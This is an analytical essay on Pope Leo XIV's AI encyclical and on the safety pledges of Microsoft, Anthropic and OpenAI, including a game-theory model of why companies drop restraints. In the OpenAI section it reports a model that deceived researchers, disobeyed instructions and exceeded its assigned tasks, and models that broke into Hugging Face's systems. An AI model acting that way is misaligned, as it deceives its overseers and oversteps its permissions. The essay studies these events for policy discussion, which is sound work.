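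Leo gives the task to politics rather than leaving it to the companies. But in paragraph 107 he doesn't specify which governments should act, how much they should slow AI, or when they may stop slowing it. Governments could require a licence to train the largest models, cap the computing power that a company may use, or make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Unlike a cap, which slows every company it covers, liability slows only those that expect to lose in court.

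Any single country that slowed its own companies would also worry about losing ground to its rivals. Subsidiarity allows larger bodies to handle what smaller ones can't, so it doesn't rule out a worldwide authority. John XXIII used similar reasoning in April 1963, six months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when he argued that worldwide problems call for a public authority with worldwide reach. On 30 October 2026, five months after the encyclical came out, Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

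One advantage of this approach is that governments can agree to wait before they agree on what they are waiting to decide. The biologists who paused some experiments in 1974 did this. But most of them depended on public grants, while AI companies have investors who expect a return. Calls for a pause had become much louder by September 2026, but Wysocki (2026) points out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo had been talking about one long before.

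Slowing AI also has drawbacks, and in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Leo neglects them. Häggström favours more caution than the market would produce, and he praises paragraph 107. But he objects that Leo dwells on the jobs automation destroys without properly weighing them against the two centuries of growth it made possible. A community that deliberated for five years about an AI able to design new medicines would be choosing to wait on behalf of patients who died in the meantime.

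### "Disarming" AI

In paragraph 110, Leo calls on people to "disarm" AI. In *Safeguarding the human*, the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt's collection of responses to the encyclical, the theologian Martin Kirschner reads this as an attack on monopolies and on a "culture of power" that damages truth and democracy and ends in war. He admires Leo for asking who controls the technology and who benefits from it.

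The word "disarm" works well as rhetoric because it places AI companies and governments in an arms race, but it is harder to use as an instruction. Inspectors can count warheads, but AI has no obvious equivalent to dismantle, because the same model can tutor a child and plan a cyberattack. One government might disarm AI by breaking up its largest AI company, while another might build a state-owned rival to that company and claim that this also counts as disarmament because it weakens a monopoly.

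The meaning is clearest for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The Vatican discussed these weapons sixteen months before the encyclical in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that two of its departments issued under Francis. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) reports that the note called them a "cause for grave ethical concern" and an "existential risk", and cited Francis's demand for a ban. A treaty could ban such weapons in one sentence, but its drafters would still have to define how much a human operator must do.

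The philosopher Norbert Paulo, also at Eichstätt, finds the encyclical too vague in key areas because Leo often describes problems only in general terms. He is also wary of its central image, which contrasts the Tower of Babel with Jerusalem. A contrast between a doomed city and a holy one leaves little room for technology that does both good and harm, as most technology does. But Paulo adds that Leo is not pessimistic about AI.

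The passages on work support Paulo's criticism. According to Transformer, Leo recommends retraining for people who lose their jobs, mentions new kinds of taxation and wants the wealth spread globally, but gives no specifics. Retraining can help when one industry shrinks while others are hiring, but it would do little if AI replaced workers in most industries at once.

A defender could reply that popes are supposed to leave the details to others, as Leo XIII left the $600 figure to Ryan, but that approach suited an industry that changed slowly. Fifteen years passed before Ryan published his figure, and by Leo XIV's own account, a statement about AI may become outdated much sooner.

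### Who decides what counts as moral

Companies try to align AI, or make its aims and conduct match what people intend or value. Leo argues in paragraph 107 that making AI more moral won't be enough "if that morality is determined by a few". He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks involved. He warns that otherwise the moral vision of those who control AI will become "the invisible infrastructure of these systems".

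If millions of people ask the same chatbot whether to move an ailing parent into a care home, a slight leaning towards personal freedom or family duty, acquired in training, could change what many families do. This would happen without any parliamentary debate, and no single user could detect the pattern.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar complaint about the people who study existential risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, combining transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should create as much well-being as possible, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism holds that an action's effects on the distant future can matter more than its effects on people now alive.

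These beliefs can change which policy a government chooses, even when nobody disputes the probabilities. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If so, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives on average, or ten billion. If only the 8 billion people now alive are counted, the same reduction saves 8,000. A government that could instead save a million people from malaria for the same money would choose to reduce the risk of extinction if it used the first figure, and to fight malaria if it used the second.

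The same beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. They doubt that most people would put this in the same class as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that such values are unusual is suggestive. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, people who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of these. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. That survey is old and covers one association, so it isn't good evidence about today's researchers. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view can be right, but they object to relying on a single rare view when the outcome affects everybody.

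Leo's worry about the values that companies build into machines resembles Cremer and Kemp's worry about the values that scholars build into a definition. In both cases, a small group can make a moral choice that outsiders mistake for a technical one. Cremer and Kemp propose studying how a catastrophe could happen separately from what would be bad about it, and letting the public deliberate about the second question. Leo could accept only part of this, because the Church doesn't think a majority can make something right.

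Leo's own position is also awkward. Cremer and Kemp define an elite as decision-makers whom a random draw from the population would be unlikely to select, and the cardinals who elect popes fit that definition. Leo can answer that he has no power to put Catholic morality into anyone's software. But someone still has to write the "shared standards of social justice" that he wants to apply to AI.

The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, doubts that shared standards are the right goal. He argues that people may agree on something bad or trivial, and that a variety of views about how to live may be good in itself. He is more attracted to decentralised AI, in which no single set of voices drowns out the rest. Decentralisation would suit the chatbot that advises families, since they could consult several with different outlooks. But it would be dangerous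 for a system that could help someone build a biological weapon, because every additional supplier would give that person another chance to find one willing to help.

Häggström adds that AI very likely wrote large parts of the encyclical. He cites two short analyses, one of which names Anthropic's Claude as the most likely assistant. Even if they are right, the model may not have supplied any of the ideas, and Häggström has no general objection to using AI for drafting. But if a company's model helped shape a papal letter about who decides the morality of AI, that would be a good example of what Leo warns about in paragraph 107.

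### Human greatness without enhancement

Leo rejects transhumanism. Katharina Karl, a theologian at Eichstätt, explains that he sees human greatness in vulnerability and finitude, not in superiority. A person with dementia therefore has as much dignity as a genius, and people don't need to outperform machines to keep their dignity. Unlike Bostrom, Leo would presumably not consider it a catastrophe if people remained mortal.

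He can't mean that people should stay as vulnerable as they are, since the Church runs thousands of hospitals. A vaccine gives a healthy person new resistance to disease, and hardly anyone calls it transhumanism. A ban on enhancement would have to distinguish the vaccine from, for example, a gene that slowed ageing, and an appeal to vulnerability doesn't provide a way to do that.

Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image. Harcourt agrees that human beings are special but argues that nobody needs theology to see it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond. Everyone would object to eating people even if they had already died, so killing cannot be the only thing wrong with it. People also give one another names instead of numbers, and treat the dead with solemnity. Harcourt argues that these responses come before any theory, and that religions and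 moral philosophies are later attempts to explain them.

His argument makes it easier for secular humanists to agree with the pope, but it is weaker as a foundation because people haven't always responded to everyone in this way. Slave traders recorded people as numbered cargo. The same responses can also extend to machines, as some users now name chatbots and mourn them when a company withdraws them. The belief that God made every person in his image doesn't depend on how anyone feels. A secular humanist needs another reason to include everybody, such as people's capacity to suffer.

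### What the encyclical leaves out

Transformer mainly objects that Leo doesn't discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work) or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. It finds the encyclical dated, like a 2022 paper on AI ethics, and softer than *Antiqua et nova*. Häggström calls the omission of human extinction "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging text.

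The comparison with *Antiqua et nova* is right but gives the older text slightly too much credit. A passage quoted by Willison (2025) mentions artificial general intelligence and possible superhuman abilities, but mostly as things people are optimistic about. It then warns against turning to AI for a meaning that only God can give. *Antiqua et nova* used the term "existential risk" for autonomous weapons. It still went further than the encyclical, which carries more authority in the Church.

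Häggström traces the omission to paragraph 99, in which Leo insists that AI only imitates some functions of human intelligence and doesn't understand what it produces. He suggests that someone who believes this may easily assume that AI could never threaten humanity's position. He also sees a tension with paragraph 98, where Leo admits that nobody fully knows how these systems work. Häggström thinks Leo is wrong to deny that AI understands, but he respects that view more from a pope than from secular critics who call AI mere statistics, because the brain is also made of simple parts and a Catholic can at least reply that people have souls as well.

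Even if Leo is right about understanding, that doesn't make AI safe. A virus understands nothing and can kill millions. In a related point, Harcourt calls Bostrom's imaginary machine that destroys humanity to make paper clips "super stupid", because it can't judge what is worth doing. He may be using the word correctly, but the machine would be just as deadly.

Other defences of Leo's silence are better. A commenter on Transformer's article replied that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue or level off, and that exaggerated warnings could backfire. UnHerd praises the encyclical for avoiding "criti-hype", dire warnings that double as advertising, such as an executive's worry that his product is powerful enough to enslave the world. Companies have a motive to exaggerate, but many scientists who give the same warnings have nothing to sell. The Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti wrote in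 Transformer that superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight".

Leo could have covered the danger without adopting the values that Cremer and Kemp criticise. People don't have to be utilitarians or transhumanists to think that the death of everyone now alive would be a catastrophe. The political brakes he wants in paragraph 107 would also reduce this risk if governments applied them to the most capable systems. But a government that read only the encyclical might apply them to hiring software and not to superintelligence.

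### Effects by December 2026

The encyclical quickly found supporters in politics. *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak, 2026) reports that the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders on 2 June about the encyclical's implications for AI policy. Later that month, *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reported that Catholic policy experts thought the encyclical was shaping discussion in Washington and could help lead to rules on children's online safety and worker protection. Both issues already had strong support, so it will be hard to tell how much the pope added.

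Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and a Silicon Valley congressman endorsed the encyclical within about three months (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). Their support suggests that Leo reached people well outside the Church. It may also reflect how little the text requires of any particular company. In September, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh wrote in *Thought for the week* only that the encyclical may influence regulation by reinforcing calls for international cooperation and for safeguards on privacy, labour and transparency.

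Leo continued to press the issue on 2 December, when he urged Nobel Peace Prize winners to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace", the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument of peace'* reports. The laureates were meeting in Rome to discuss nuclear weapons, the climate and AI. No known law or treaty had yet resulted from the encyclical, and no government had slowed AI development in its name.

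## Humanist superintelligence and the pledges of AI companies

When Pope Leo called to "disarm" AI, he gave the task to politics, but for now the companies that build AI mostly set their own pace. Some have adopted principles that any humanist could endorse. Because the people who write these principles also run the laboratories, they can put them into effect at once and drop them just as quickly.

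### Microsoft's version of humanism

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes advanced AI that would be "subordinate" and "controllable", work within limits, specialise in particular problems and have little freedom to act by itself. Suleyman puts avoiding harm before speed and writes that "humans matter more than AI".

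He thinks a superintelligence would need both alignment and containment, which means keeping it secure and under control. A system that kept improving itself would need both permanently, and every developer in the world would have to provide them. He had met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to guarantee this.

Suleyman's best example of a limited system is medical. Microsoft's diagnostic program solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% and ordered more tests. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the gap in a real hospital would be smaller. A program that only diagnoses illness has few ways to escape human control, so a narrow scope is a safeguard. But Suleyman also promises everyone a much broader system, an AI companion that will help them learn, get things done and feel supported.

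He accepts that human control will mean giving up some capability, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. Albergotti believes the concern is genuine but points out that it suits Microsoft's business, since companies that buy software value reliability over brilliance. Microsoft was also only just entering the race. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from research on artificial general intelligence and limited the size of the models it could train.

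### When Microsoft would stop

A month later, Suleyman pledged to Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He called containment and alignment "red lines".

The pledge is much less clear about who decides. In his essay, Suleyman asks "who makes that assessment?" and leaves the question open. In the interview, he named three capabilities that would raise the risk: setting its own goals, improving its own code and acting autonomously. He wanted more audits, more contact with governments and public declarations of how close a company's systems were to these capabilities. He didn't say how much of any of these capabilities would make Microsoft stop.

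Microsoft was already seeking one of the three, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Suleyman said that performance gains would come from RSI and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". This doesn't clearly breach the later pledge, because he could say that nothing Microsoft had built could yet run away. But if a test found a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model would evade its controls, one executive could call that a potential to run away, another could call the model well contained, and both could claim to be keeping the pledge.

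A framework that Microsoft published in February 2025 also promises a pause if the company finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, but Microsoft's executives make the final decision. The company has been stricter where its own money was at stake. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman has warned* reports that, under Microsoft's revised contract with OpenAI, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence. Microsoft could appoint a similar panel to judge whether work on a system is safe enough to continue.

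The pledge has had little time to be tested. The diagnostic program predates it, and Suleyman told Axios that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce models as advanced as the leading ones. On that timetable, Microsoft would probably not have faced a costly decision to stop before the end of 2026.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, before Suleyman called his position novel in the industry. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each would require. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This was clearer than Microsoft's pledge because it stated when the company would have to act, though it left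 the safeguards for the most dangerous models largely undefined.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was unlikely to help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, so it added stronger security and filters to block dangerous answers. In the personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who later led the policy's revision says they believe the filters would not have become as hard to evade without the policy.

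On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.
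2. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic had little hope that a warning from one company would lead to rules for all.
3. No company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before keeping it required a large sacrifice.

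Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Apart from these promises, Anthropic sets itself public goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

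Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their argument relies heavily on the danger that rivals pose anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve the decision. The policy requires outside review only when Anthropic judges that a report covers a highly capable model and that important information has been removed from the public version.

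### A broken promise or a sensible revision

The Center for AI Safety organised a protest on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Metzinger, who had called the EU's guidelines ethics washing. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic's offering still raised over $81 billion, the most in history.

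The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is unfair to the change of February 2026, which the company announced and explained the same day, but it fits an earlier change better. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from 2025, noted that Anthropic's page listing past versions didn't highlight a change to one of its first promises, although a linked document marked it. The more serious charge is that Anthropic is racing to build something it considers dangerous, and the company couldn't answer that charge by rewording its policy.

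Anthropic's defenders can say that the promise was never absolute. In the essay, the employee who led the rewrite says the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving many people a different impression. The employee also argues that rigid promises can make AI less safe. Staff had concentrated on a few security measures because the old policy seemed to require them, and may have neglected ordinary ones. When a requirement seems unreasonable, people also start to follow its wording and ignore its purpose. The employee asks critics to judge each change on its merits.

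This is a good argument for revising the list of safeguards, because nobody in 2023 could have known which ones would work, but it is a weaker defence of dropping the pause. A promise to stop is most useful when the company would rather continue. If the company can cancel the promise at that point, outsiders learn something about its intentions but gain no protection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. But if critics attack only the companies that make promises, other companies will learn not to make any.

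Companies can adopt and revise their own rules faster than governments can pass laws. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards 20 months after publishing its first policy, while the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight won't apply until more than six years after the Commission proposed them. By 26 May 2026, 13 weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic had issued three further versions. Legislators can also copy what works, and Anthropic says policies like its own helped shape laws in California and New York. But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them, without outside approval.

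### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI provides evidence that a company can also restrain itself even when it has something to lose. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help.

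The decision is encouraging because OpenAI withheld a nearly finished product in a very competitive market. But a model that deceives people and exceeds its permissions would also annoy paying customers, so OpenAI's commercial interests at least partly favored withholding it. The sacrifice was also limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI had been willing to release a dangerous model that it thought it could control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules called for stronger safeguards at that level, and the company launched the model in September.

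OpenAI's pause in research is probably better evidence of restraint against its commercial interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI has said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The pause delayed future models as well as current sales, but it came after an accident, as restraint did in most of Nazaretyan's examples.

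### Why two companies may both drop a restraint

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under such competition, two companies might both abandon a restraint that both would prefer to keep.

Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10 units of profit. Each can keep a restraint, such as pausing until its safeguards are ready, or drop it. If both keep it or both drop it, each earns 5. If only one drops it, that company earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each company that drops it also creates a risk of disaster that costs each of them 2. So if only A drops it, A ends up with 8 − 2 = 6 and B with 2 − 2 = 0. If both drop it, each ends up with 5 − 4 = 1.

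| | B keeps the restraint | B drops the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the restraint** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A drops the restraint** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by dropping the restraint, whatever it expects B to do. A gets 6 instead of 5 if B keeps the restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B drops it. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1, although both could have had 5. This can happen even if neither is greedy or careless.

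The result depends on the numbers. A company that drops the restraint gains 3 in profit and loses 2 through the added risk. If it expected to lose 4 instead, it would keep the restraint even if its rival didn't. Critics can therefore ask why a company that warns of human extinction doesn't stop by itself. Anthropic would answer that if it stopped, less careful developers would take its place and the danger would increase. That may be true, but every company can believe this about itself, and none will stop if they all do.

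The employee who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, although the policy describes a "collective action problem". Which view fits would depend on the rival. If B believes there is no risk, it expects to earn 5 whether both companies keep the restraint or both drop it, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. A could not persuade B to sign one, but a law could still bind B.

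### What would make a restraint last

A law can change the result by making it unprofitable to drop the restraint. In the example, dropping it brings a net gain of 1, so a fine of 2 would be enough to make both companies keep it if every violation were punished. If regulators caught only half of violations, the fine would have to be more than 2. Real fines would have to be enormous to match the value of leading in AI, and they would not apply to a rival in a country without such a law.

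Verification helps companies that want to cooperate but don't trust each other. An agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because A could still get 6 by secretly breaking it. But if the companies face the same choice with every new generation of models, and B can detect a breach and drop its own restraint from then on, A would gain 1 in the first generation and lose 4 in every later one. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safeguards depends on evidence of what competitors are doing, which the company admits it will often lack.

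In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from the inside. This is a step towards letting AI companies check whether their rivals keep their pledges, but the rivals would have to trust these assessors and admit assessors of their own. Even then, the threat of retaliation would fail if the first company to build superintelligence gained a permanent lead, because its rivals would have no later chance to retaliate.

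Liability would make a company pay for harm to others. In the example, A considers the loss of 2 that it suffers from the risk it creates, but ignores B's loss of 2 from the same risk and any harm to the public. If a court could make A compensate B, dropping the restraint would bring A a net loss of 1. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that people have begun to sue AI companies over systems that escaped control. But a company can pay no more than it owns, and no courts would remain after human extinction. Liability therefore suits accidents that people survive, but existential risk needs rules that apply before the harm occurs.

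The companies now ask for common rules. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI proposes that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new threshold, but doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

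The two-company example suggests that companies would make such requests, since each can accept more restraint if its rivals must accept it too. But a company gives up nothing by asking for a rule that doesn't exist yet. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The companies could answer such doubts by publicly backing a bill that sets a threshold, gives inspectors access to their laboratories and fines them for going ahead without permission.
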